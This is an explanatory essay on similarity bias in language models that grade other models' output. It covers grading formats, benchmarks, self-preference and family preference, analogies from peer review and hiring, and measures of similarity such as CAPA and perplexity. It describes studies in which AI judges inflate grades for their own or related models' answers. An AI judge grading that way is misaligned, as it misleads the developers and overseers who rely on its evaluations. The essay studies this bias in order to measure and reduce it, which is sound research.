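# Similarity bias when language models grade other language models

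## Language models as graders and the bias towards similar models

Language models now grade the output of other language models on a large scale. A developer gives one model a task, another model's answer and marking instructions, and the first model returns a grade. This is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The model that grades is the *judge*, and the model that wrote the answer is the *candidate*. *Similarity bias* is credit that a judge gives a candidate because the two are alike, beyond what the quality of the output deserves.

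Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that developers use model judges because human grading is slow and expensive, while older automatic measures mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text. Much of the early confidence in the method came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. That figure is an average over many candidates, so it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements are random or all favour the same few models.

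### Three ways to grade

A judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade an answer. It reads the instructions, the task and the answer as one text, then writes a continuation that contains the grade. When it reaches the grade, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Software can therefore record either the grade the model writes or the average of all possible grades, weighted by probability. If a judge puts 10% on a score of 3, 60% on 4 and 30% on 5, the averaged score is 4.2.

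In the simplest format, the judge scores each answer on a scale, often 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. This needs only one call per answer, but the scores are coarse, so two answers of slightly different quality may both get an 8. Zheng and colleagues also expected such scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when a different model is the judge.

In the pairwise format, the judge gets two answers to the same task and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that models agree with people more closely on these comparisons than on scores. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 candidates to 4,950 for 100. Evaluators usually turn the verdicts into a ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a strength and makes the odds of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths. The Elo ratings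 on many leaderboards are these strengths on a different scale.

The third format breaks the task into a rubric, a list of criteria, and asks for a yes/no verdict on each. A weighted sum then turns the verdicts into a grade. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the training of a model for long research reports, the judge may also give half credit, and the score is

(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K) / (sum of the positive weights),

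where v is the verdict on a criterion (0, 0.5 or 1) and w is its weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and verdicts of 1, 0.5 and 0, an answer scores 4/6, or 0.67. Some systems mix the formats: the judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) rates each criterion from 0 to 4.

### Where the grades go

Benchmarks are the most visible use of language models as graders. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a benchmark called GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks on long professional documents and 1,275 criteria. One judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each criterion and is not told which model wrote the answer. An attempt counts only if it passes every criterion, which magnifies small biases in the judge. Suppose a task has 13 criteria and a candidate has an independent 95% chance of passing each one. It would pass the whole task 51% of the time. If the judge's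 leniency towards that candidate raised the chance to 96% per criterion, it would pass 59% of the time.

Leaderboards often use pairwise verdicts. For GDPval-AA, a ranking based on 220 work tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis draws one judge per comparison from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and hides the names of the two candidates. The company uses the same three judges for pairwise comparisons in another benchmark, where it says it uses a panel to reduce bias towards the judge's own model or family. It checked a different panel for this bias in a legal benchmark and found little, but still kept three judges.

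Grades also shape training data. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models apply a rubric to each sampled answer, and their median credit for each criterion becomes a training label for a new grading model. Taking the median discounts a single outlying judge but doesn't correct a bias that most of the judges share. Developers also set criteria for ordinary chat data. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), those for the Chinese model GLM-5 include creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues.

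In reinforcement learning the grade is itself the training signal. The model in training writes answers, a judge grades them, and the training algorithm makes highly graded kinds of answer more likely. The same survey gives DeepSeek-V4 as an example, whose developers use a grading model for tasks that are hard to verify. In one experiment in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge is Qwen3-8B and the model in training is Qwen3-4B, a smaller member of the same family. Any soft spot that the first has for the second goes straight into the training signal. (The final evaluation in that experiment uses GPT-4o, from another developer.)

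### Similarity bias and its neighbours

Similarity bias takes several forms, depending on how closely the candidate model is related to the judge. *Self-preference* is similarity bias towards the judge's own output. For example, a judge might pick its own summaries over an unrelated model's in 60 of 100 pairs, even though human readers find the two sets equally good. *Family preference* is similarity bias towards other models from the judge's developer or model line. A judge with this bias might pick a smaller related model's summaries in 56 of 100 equally matched pairs. Similarity bias can also favor models outside the judge's family. If models from two developers have both learned the same wrong date for a treaty, one may mark the other's wrong answer as correct.

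None of this requires a model to have a sense of self. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) stress in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that they use "self" only in an empirical sense, and that a model can favour its own text without recognising it. "Prefer" and "favour" likewise describe a pattern in the grades.

Judges have other faults that can look like similarity bias in a table of results. A judge with *position bias* favors an answer because of its place in the prompt, for example by picking whichever answer comes first. A judge with *length bias* favors longer answers, whoever wrote them. Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by taking answers that contained a list, having GPT-4 rephrase the list, and adding the rephrased version in front of the original. The longer answers contained no new information, but two of the three judges preferred them in 91%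 of cases. *Severity* is how strictly a judge grades all candidates alike. If one judge gives two answers 8 and 7 and another gives them 6 and 5, the second is more severe, but they agree on the order and the gap.

Similarity bias depends on the particular pairing of judge and candidate. Other biases can also favor models from the judge's own family. If a judge rewards length and related models write long answers, those models score higher, but so would an unrelated model that wrote at the same length. One way to tell the two biases apart is to pad the unrelated model's answer and grade it again.

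Judges' biases about answer order and padding have also changed over time. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of answers for seven language models and subtracted the verdict changes that also occurred when the same prompt was repeated. The swap changed at most 6% of verdicts in the five models from 2026, compared with 37% and 21% in the two older ones. All five newer models marked padded answers down, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. Older open models are still used as judges, and their position bias is severe. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 as judges and found that the winner changed with the order in 55% of pairs.

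### A judge that favours its relatives may be right

Take a judge from developer X and two candidates, X-small from the same developer and Y-small from a competitor. Over 100 prompts, the judge picks X-small 70 times. This looks like favouritism, and it may be, but it may also be a correct report that X-small is the better model. The count alone cannot tell the two apart:

| Prompts on which X-small really was better | Prompts on which the judge picked X-small | Net extra picks for X-small |
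|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 |

The person running the grading sees only the middle column. The last row is more misleading than the one above it, because an even split suggests a neutral judge when the judge shows just as much favouritism.

This confusion of favouritism with quality (the *quality confound*) is systematic. Evaluators pick strong models as judges, and a developer that makes one strong model tends to make others. So we should expect other models from a judge's developer to do well even if every judge is fair.

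Awuni and colleagues show that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families can badly mismeasure bias, because the result depends on how strong the candidates are. Across their four families, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with candidate strength. Qwen, the strongest, appeared to favour itself by 16 percentage points, and Yi, the weakest, by about zero. When they instead compared each judge's support for its own family with other judges' support for the same candidates, both families got the same lift from their own judge, 7.6 points.

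Public rankings raise the same puzzle. In late November 2026, nine of the top fifteen entries in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* were Claude models (some of them one model at two effort settings), and Claude Opus 5 was one of the three judges. Family preference might explain this, or Anthropic's models may simply be good at these tasks. OpenAI also had a model on the panel but no entry in the top fifteen, while Meta and Moonshot AI, which had no model on the panel, had entries within ten points of first place. Finding out requires either a *reference score*, which is a measure of quality that does not come from the judge under test, or a comparison with how other judges grade the same work.

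### How the question arose

Researchers suspected self-preference around the time they began using language models as graders. Zheng and colleagues called it "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, and compared the win rates that model judges and humans gave to six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, they could not determine whether the bias existed. They added that a controlled experiment would be difficult because it was hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

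A year later, Panickssery and colleagues studied whether models' ability to recognise their own text was linked to their preference for it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked separately which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own text with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90%, and the better a version was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference. They trained other versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, and found the same relationship between recognition and preference. They also attached false author labels, and on one of the two sets of articles the GPT models then preferred whichever summary was labelled with their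 own name. On the other set, and with Llama 2, the labels made no clear difference. The researchers acknowledged that a correlation could not prove that recognition causes the preference.

The study's evidence that the preference was undeserved was weaker than its evidence linking the preference to recognition. It rested partly on adding the share of pairs in which one judge preferred its own text to the share in which the other preferred its own. The total should be 1 if the two judges agree about quality, and it was higher. But a poor judge can also raise the total. For example, if one model writes the better text in 90% of pairs and judges accurately, while the other judges at random, the first prefers its own text 90% of the time and the second 50%. The shares add up to 1.4 without any favouritism. Llama 2 was close to judging at random, since it reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries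 changed places. A later test by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, attributed most of the self-preference in earlier studies to uncertain judges.

Later sections test these early results. From 2025 on, researchers did more to account for quality and also studied judges' bias towards text from other models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that undeserved self-preference persisted, particularly on items that the judge itself got wrong. According to Awuni and colleagues, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) adjusted for quality and reported a bias towards models from the judge's own family, while Goel and colleagues (2025) found that judges favour models that function as they do, whether or not they belong to the same family. Rubrics may help, since *DR Tulu* argues that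 concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's biases. But Pombal and colleagues (2026), whom Awuni and colleagues also cite, found same-family preference in rubric grading too.

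## What studies of peer review and hiring show about assessors who resemble candidates

When an assessor rates similar candidates highly, the reason can be unclear, whether the assessor is a person or a language model. A scientist who praises a former co-author's paper may be doing a friend a favour, or may be one of the few people able to see how good the paper is. The first explanation is *affinity bias*, the tendency to favour people who share one's traits, training or views. It often occurs alongside *homophily*, the tendency to associate with similar people, which affects who assesses whom.

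The second explanation is that similar assessors are better informed. Someone who works on the same problems as a candidate can judge the work more accurately, which should raise the marks of good work and lower the marks of bad work. If similar assessors favour candidates like themselves, an organisation should keep them from assessing those candidates. But if they're better informed, doing so would exclude its best assessors.

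### Comparing reviewers of the same manuscript

The simplest way to hold quality fixed is to compare two assessors of the same work. Differences between papers then can't explain a consistent gap between the scores of close and distant reviewers.

In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts that the journal PLOS ONE received in 2011 and 2012. They measured likeness between reviewers and authors by the number of steps between them in the co-author network. A reviewer who had ever written a paper with one of the authors was at distance 1, a co-author of a co-author was at distance 2, and everyone else was at distance 3 or more. They converted the reviewers' recommendations into scores from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept).

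Across all manuscripts, reviewers one step closer gave first-round scores 0.195 points higher on average. When the researchers compared only reviewers of the same manuscript, the difference fell to 0.088, or 0.107 after they adjusted for how prominent the reviewers were. So differences in manuscript quality accounted for about half of the apparent favouritism, perhaps because editors sent better manuscripts to closer reviewers.

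The remaining effect was still large enough to matter to an author. In direct comparisons, co-authors scored a manuscript 0.42 points higher on average than reviewers at distance 3 or more, and the gap was 0.23 in a regression that accounted for prominence. The researchers estimated that a co-author would recommend rejection 7% of the time, compared with 20% for the most distant reviewers. Yet closeness explained less than 1% of the variation in scores within a manuscript, because reviewers disagreed so much. Their agreement was 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A bias of this size is easy to miss in a single review, but unlike random disagreement, it doesn't average out when close reviewers judge many of an author's papers.

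This design can't establish who is right. Close reviewers may overrate a paper, or distant ones may underrate it.

Teplitskiy and colleagues considered three explanations for why closeness matters: nepotism, shared tastes on soft criteria such as novelty, and membership of the same "school of thought", meaning shared views on contested scientific questions and methods. PLOS ONE asks reviewers to judge scientific validity alone, which should leave little room for taste. It also accepts about 70% of submissions, so authors aren't competing for scarce space and a reviewer has less reason to help a friend. Reviewers at distance 2, who had little to gain personally, still scored manuscripts about 0.09 points higher than those further away. The researchers concluded that schools of thought were the most likely cause. Their argument is indirect, the 0.09-point difference is small, and reviewers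 may have ignored the instruction to judge only validity, as the researchers admit.

Reviewers can also favor authors from their own country. *Lack of peer reviewer diversity advantages scientists from wealthier countries* compares reviewers of the same manuscript, using 204,718 submissions to 60 journals of the Institute of Physics' publishing arm between 2018 and 2022. Reviewers from the corresponding author's country were 4.78 percentage points more likely to be positive than the manuscript's other reviewers.

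How much an author gains from reviewers' bias toward compatriots depends on how often compatriots review their work. If compatriots write 40% of the reviews for authors from one country and 5% for authors from another, the first group gains 1.9 points on average and the second 0.2. The better-represented country comes out ahead even if every reviewer is equally biased. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of model judges drawn from a few developers.

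Homophily also affects who is chosen as an assessor. Helmer, Schottdorf and Neef studied 9,000 editors and 43,000 reviewers of the Frontiers journals and found that editors of both genders favoured reviewers of their own gender. When PLOS ONE let authors suggest reviewers, authors had suggested more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their manuscripts. Another analysis of the journal's neuroscience section states its result in its title, *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*.

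### Assigning examiners at random

Comparing reviewers of the same manuscript doesn't fully isolate the effect of closeness to the author. Editors choose the reviewers, and the close ones may differ from the distant ones in other ways, such as being more lenient with everybody. Random assignment at least ensures that strong candidates aren't assigned to similar assessors more often than weak ones are.

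Spain's entry exams for judges and prosecutors come close to a laboratory experiment because a lottery helps determine which committee examines each candidate. After a multiple-choice test, officials draw a letter of the alphabet and assign candidates to committees by surname, starting from that letter. Each committee gives two oral exams on different branches of law, and candidates must pass both. In *Do recruiters prefer applicants with similar skills?*, Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga (2009) followed 9,299 candidates who reached the oral exams between 2003 and 2007, and the 27 committees that examined them. They measured similarity in skills, calculating for each committee the share of its professors, judges and court secretaries who specialised in civil or criminal law, the main subjects of the first oral exam.

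Specialists graded their own subject more harshly. When the share of specialists on a committee was one standard deviation higher, marks in the first oral exam were 0.25 points lower out of 25. Yet the people these committees hired were slightly stronger in the specialists' subjects. On the multiple-choice test, which mostly covers the same material, they had scored 0.42 points higher out of 100, or about 5% of a standard deviation.

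Harsh marking can favour similar candidates when candidates must pass two exams. Suppose Ana would score 15 in the first exam and 12 in the second, and Bea would score 12 and 15. A committee that requires 14 in the first and 12 in the second passes Ana and fails Bea, while one that requires 12 and then 14 does the reverse. Each committee hires the candidate who is stronger in the exam where it is stricter, even though it gives no one an undeserved mark.

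Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga argue that this strictness can be rational, because an examiner should set a higher bar in the subject they can judge more accurately. But they concede that specialists may instead care more about their own subject, and that their data can't separate the two explanations. Similarity bias in model judges can likewise go unnoticed in the criteria. A judge that is strict about code and lax about prose will favour candidates that code well, even if it marks every candidate's code by the same standard.

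The same exams also produced evidence against affinity bias. In *Can Gender Parity Break the Glass Ceiling?* (accepted for publication in 2009), Bagues and Esteve-Volart studied 150,000 candidates for the Spanish judiciary from 1987 to 2007. Both women and men were less likely to get a post when the lottery assigned them to a committee with more members of their own gender.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found something similar for research topics, in the best-controlled experiment of the group. They ran part of a grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150, from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. A librarian gave each proposal keywords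 from the standard medical vocabulary, and the team compared these with the keywords of each reviewer's own publications.

Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. After adjusting for differences between proposals and in reviewers' general strictness, the closest reviewers scored proposals 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones did, about half a standard deviation of the adjusted scores. Counting only the closest reviewers for each proposal would have moved proposals by an average of about 32 places in the ranking of 150, though some of that movement would be noise from using fewer reviewers.

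Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and Boudreau and colleagues think this is more likely because experts notice more flaws than because they want to hold back competitors. An idea's merits are often plain to any competent reader, but it usually takes someone who has tried something similar to see why it won't work. The researchers looked for signs of rivalry and found none. Scores fell steadily with closeness instead of dropping sharply for the closest proposals, and the effect didn't differ significantly by seniority or gender, though the seniority and gender tests used only 689 pairs and could have missed a sizeable difference.

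This result and the PLOS ONE results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different kinds of closeness. Boudreau and colleagues compared topics and hid the names. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured ties between people, and PLOS ONE reviewers could see who the authors were. The reviewers in the Boudreau study also judged six-page proposals, while those at PLOS ONE judged finished papers. Two scientists can study the same hormone and disagree about how to study it. To predict even the direction of the effect, we need to know in what respect the assessor and candidate are alike.

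### Using later outcomes to separate favouritism from information

None of these studies independently measured the quality of the work being assessed. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, did so for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li's 2013 draft covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

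The core of the analysis is one equation:

D = α₀ + α₁Q + α₂R + α₃RQ + other terms.

D is 1 if the application wins funding and 0 if it doesn't, Q is its quality, and R is 1 if it is related to a reviewer. The coefficient α₂ measures bias, the advantage that related applications get regardless of quality. The coefficient α₃ measures expertise, the extra weight that quality carries among related applications. The other terms account for how selective the committee was and the applicant's background.

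Some invented funding rates, in per cent, show why this works:

| | Weak, unrelated | Weak, related | Strong, unrelated | Strong, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism only | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Better information only | 20 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Strong applications have the same ten-point advantage in the first two rows, so they can't show whether favouritism or better information is the cause. Weak applications can, because favouritism helps them and better information hurts them. In the last row the two effects cancel for weak applications, so a check that used only weak ones would detect neither.

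Measuring the quality of applications that the NIH rejected was difficult. Li used the fact that the main NIH grant, the R01, requires so much preliminary evidence that applicants have often nearly finished the research they propose. They tend to publish it whether or not they get the money. Li matched each application's title to papers by the same scientist on the same topic, kept those published within a year of the review, and counted their later citations. A year is too short for the grant to have funded the work, so winning shouldn't inflate the measure.

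Citations are a rough measure of quality, and reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so applicants whom reviewers have cited may be better than their citation counts suggest. To address this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of committee members had cited, but who differed in how many of those members were permanent. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones but similar scientific credentials. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* reports that applicants cited by two committee members were of similar quality whether those members were permanent, temporary or one of each.

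Li found that committees were biased toward related applicants but also better at picking out good work among them. In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. (Teplitskiy and colleagues report the published figure as 2.2%.) Li also estimated in the draft that treating these applicants as if they were unrelated would have lowered the quality of NIH-funded research, measured by later publications and citations, by 2 to 3%. By 2017 Li was more cautious, writing that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

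Removing biased assessors could make decisions worse if the remaining assessors make larger random errors. Suppose a project deserves funding if its quality is above 7 out of 10. A related reviewer adds half a point to every estimate and makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. An unrelated reviewer has no bias but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2. For a project of quality 8, the related reviewer says yes more than 99% of the time and the unrelated one 69%. For a project of quality 6, the related reviewer says yes 16% of the time and the unrelated one 31%. The related reviewer is therefore more accurate on both projects, but does worse on projects just below the threshold. At quality 6.8, the related reviewer says yes 73% of the time and the unrelated one 46%.

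If the bias were larger or the gap in knowledge smaller, the harm from bias would outweigh the benefit of expertise. Li's result therefore doesn't justify using related assessors in general, and there are reasons to think it makes them look better than they are. Citations come from the same scientific community as the reviewers. If that community over-cites its established members, favouritism towards them looks justified, and Li acknowledges that this would make the estimate of bias too low. The calculation also ignores any effect of bias on the applications themselves. As Li told Love in *When the Experts Are Biased*, researchers who expect a biased committee may put less effort into their research and applications.

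### What carries over to language models

Comparing assessors of the same work is far easier when the assessors are models. PLOS ONE manuscripts got about two first-round reviews each, and Boudreau and colleagues had to recruit 142 researchers to get 14 scores per proposal. An evaluator using models can have every judge grade every candidate on the same prompts, called a crossed design, by paying for the extra calls. The evaluator can then also measure how strict each judge is in general, which Teplitskiy and colleagues did not separate from the effect of reviewers' closeness to authors.

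Assigning judges at random is still useful when each comparison gets only one judge, as in the GDPval-AA ranking. If a benchmark sent all its coding tasks to one judge and all its essays to another, the models a judge appeared to favour might just be better at the tasks it graded.

Evaluators should also account for shared judges when they calculate margins of error. Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga did this for their 9,299 candidates, who faced only 27 committees, because candidates who face the same committee are all affected by its quirks. A benchmark with 10,000 prompts and three judges can measure precisely how those judges treat each candidate, but it provides only three cases for testing whether judges in general favour models like themselves.

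Outcome checks work better for model grading than for peer review. Li had to wait years for citations, whereas a unit test can show within seconds whether a program works. Li's conditions still apply. The check has to cover outputs that the judge graded low as well as those it graded high, and the judge's grade mustn't influence the result. The check also shouldn't share the judge's preferences. A second model trained on much the same text would have the same problem as citations.

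Much of what biases human assessors doesn't apply to models. A model acting as a judge has no career to advance, no former students to help, and no prospect of a candidate returning the favour. Nepotism in the ordinary sense is therefore absent, and there's no reason to expect the human effect sizes to carry over. Names can still matter, since GPT models sometimes preferred summaries that carried their own name. A judge may also still favour its own school of thought, because that doesn't depend on friendship or gain. Two models that learned from similar data may share assumptions about what a good proof or a well-organised answer looks like. Hiding the candidate's name won't hide these assumptions, because they show in the text.

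Of the arguments from human assessors, the one for keeping related assessors is the least safe to apply to language models. Human experts are close to a piece of work because they have spent years on the subject, and in the medical school experiment they seem to have noticed more of its flaws. A judge model may be close to a candidate only because the two had similar training, in which case it may miss the same mistakes the candidate makes. Models' undeserved self-preference is strongest on questions they get wrong themselves, which is some evidence for this. In Li's terms, a positive α₃ would mean that a judge's grades follow real quality more closely for its relatives than for other candidates. If α₃ is zero or negative for models, leaving out a related judge loses no special insight into its relatives' work.

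## Measuring how alike the judge and the candidate are

A judge and a candidate can share a developer, make the same mistakes or write in the same style. One kind of likeness doesn't guarantee another, so each needs its own measure. Some measures depend on information that developers keep private.

### Known relationships between models

The simplest measure is a record of how the models are related. The judge and the candidate may be the same model, perhaps run with different settings. One may derive from the other through further training on new examples, compression, or distillation (training a new model on an existing model's output). They may belong to the same family but come from separate training runs. Or they may come from different developers who trained on much of the same text.

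Checking whether the judge and the candidate belong to the same model family requires no testing and can work well. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked answers from their own family more favourably than outside judges did, by about as much as they favoured their own answers. But models in the same family can differ a lot. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compares GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as judges. They scored the same on a test of knowledge, but GPT-4o-mini was 10.8 points worse at detecting faulty logic and 15.4 points worse at ignoring the order of the answers.

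Labels such as the developer's name also miss relationships that nobody has disclosed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On another leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

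In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) suspect that most models are related to some degree through distillation or similar training data, and say that how to measure relatedness is an open question. The other measures compare the models' behavior, so they don't require knowing how the models are related.

### CAPA, a measure of overlap in errors

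Raw agreement is a poor measure of likeness, since accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right, and so agree, on 81% of the questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

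CAPA starts with the observed agreement on multiple-choice questions. Each model gives every option a probability. If both models picked an option at random according to those probabilities, they would both pick option *o* with probability p₁(o)p₂(o). Adding this up over the options gives the chance that they agree on the question, and the average over all questions is

c_obs = average of [p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + …].

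Next comes the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. Unrelated models both choose correctly with probability a₁a₂, and both choose wrongly with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Two wrong answers may still differ. With n options there are n − 1 wrong ones, and if each model spreads its errors evenly over them, their wrong answers match with probability 1/(n − 1). So

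c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1).

When questions have different numbers of options, the formula uses the average of 1/(n − 1). CAPA is then the excess agreement as a share of the largest excess possible:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would. Positive values mean more agreement, and negative values mean less.

Suppose that every question has four options and we know only which option each model chose. We can give the chosen option a probability of 1, so that a₁ and a₂ are ordinary accuracies and c_obs is the share of questions on which the models chose the same option. Here are two pairs that both agree on 70% of questions:

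| | Stronger pair | Weaker pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both right by chance | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Same wrong answer by chance | 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.02 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.07 |
| Expected agreement | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| CAPA | 0.12 / 0.42 = 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.63 = 0.53 |

The weaker models are much more alike, because their accuracy explains less of their agreement.

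An older measure, error consistency, compares only whether the models' answers are right or wrong. Suppose two models answer a set of four-option questions, get the same half right, and always choose different wrong options on the other half. Their error consistency is 1, the maximum, but their CAPA is 0.25.

CAPA is more useful for comparing pairs of models than as an absolute scale. A model compared with an exact copy of itself scores below 1 if it is ever unsure. If both copies give 70% probability to the correct option and 10% to each of three others on every question, observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, and CAPA is 0. Unrelated models can also score well above 0 when questions vary in difficulty. Two models that always answer the easy half of a test correctly and guess independently among four options on the hard half have a CAPA of 0.33. So values are comparable only if they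 come from the same questions.

The assumption that errors spread evenly is also doubtful, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead use a baseline based on how often other models choose the same wrong answer on that question. A habit of choosing a particular letter can also create overlap. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that letter preference was the largest shared pattern in 24 models' results after overall skill, though it depended mostly on one small model. Rotating the options exposes letter preference, because the preference stays with the letter while the answer moves.

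### Do judges favour candidates that make the same mistakes?

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study both judging and training on another model's labels. For the judging experiment, they used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in 14 subjects, keeping only those that a model could answer without seeing the options. They calculated each candidate's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge from the multiple-choice answers of 39 candidates on a public leaderboard. The candidates also answered the same questions in free text. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families marked each free-text answer right or wrong without an answer key. A candidate's grade was the share of its answers marked right.

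Judges gave higher grades to candidates that were more like them. The correlation between grade and CAPA averaged 0.84. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. However, the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Much of the 0.84 correlation reflects ability, since the judges were fairly capable and so resembled capable candidates more. The researchers therefore removed whatever accuracy predicts from both the grades and the CAPA values, then correlated what was left. These partial correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B, and all nine were statistically significant. The estimates are rough because each judge graded only 38 or 39 candidates. The 95% interval for the lowest runs from 0.03 to 0.60.

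These correlations don't establish that similarity causes higher grades. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The control for accuracy is also flawed because it uses multiple-choice results, while the judges graded free-text answers. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well on free text, and five of the nine judges come from those two families. Some of the extra credit these judges gave related models may therefore have been deserved.

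We also can't tell from the correlation why a judge gives extra credit. Suppose a judge works out its own answer to each question and marks a candidate right whenever the two match, so the grade is just the observed agreement. In the table above, if the more accurate model in each pair is the judge, both judges give their candidates 70%. That grade is correct in the stronger pair, but the candidate in the weaker pair is only 50% accurate.

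Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's and found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially models related to them, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This form of similarity bias can occur without the judge favoring anything about the candidate's writing. An answer key would fix it, but would not fix a bias toward familiar prose in tasks that have no single right answer.

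Choosing a judge from another developer may also offer less protection as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that CAPA between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors.

### How predictable the text is to the judge

A language model can score any text by how well it predicts each *token* (a word or piece of a word) from what came before. The usual summary is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the tokens. *Perplexity* is the same information on another scale:

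perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

Perplexity is 2 if the typical token gets a probability of 0.5, and 4 if it gets 0.25. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own text, so a judge that gives predictable text higher scores will tend to favour itself even if it can't tell which text it wrote.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) provided early evidence for this explanation. It used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

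To look for a cause, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the choices of models and people within each group. Most of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, the pattern was similar whether or not one of the answers was their own, which suggests that predictability mattered more than authorship. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. They later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured predictable text more than people did.

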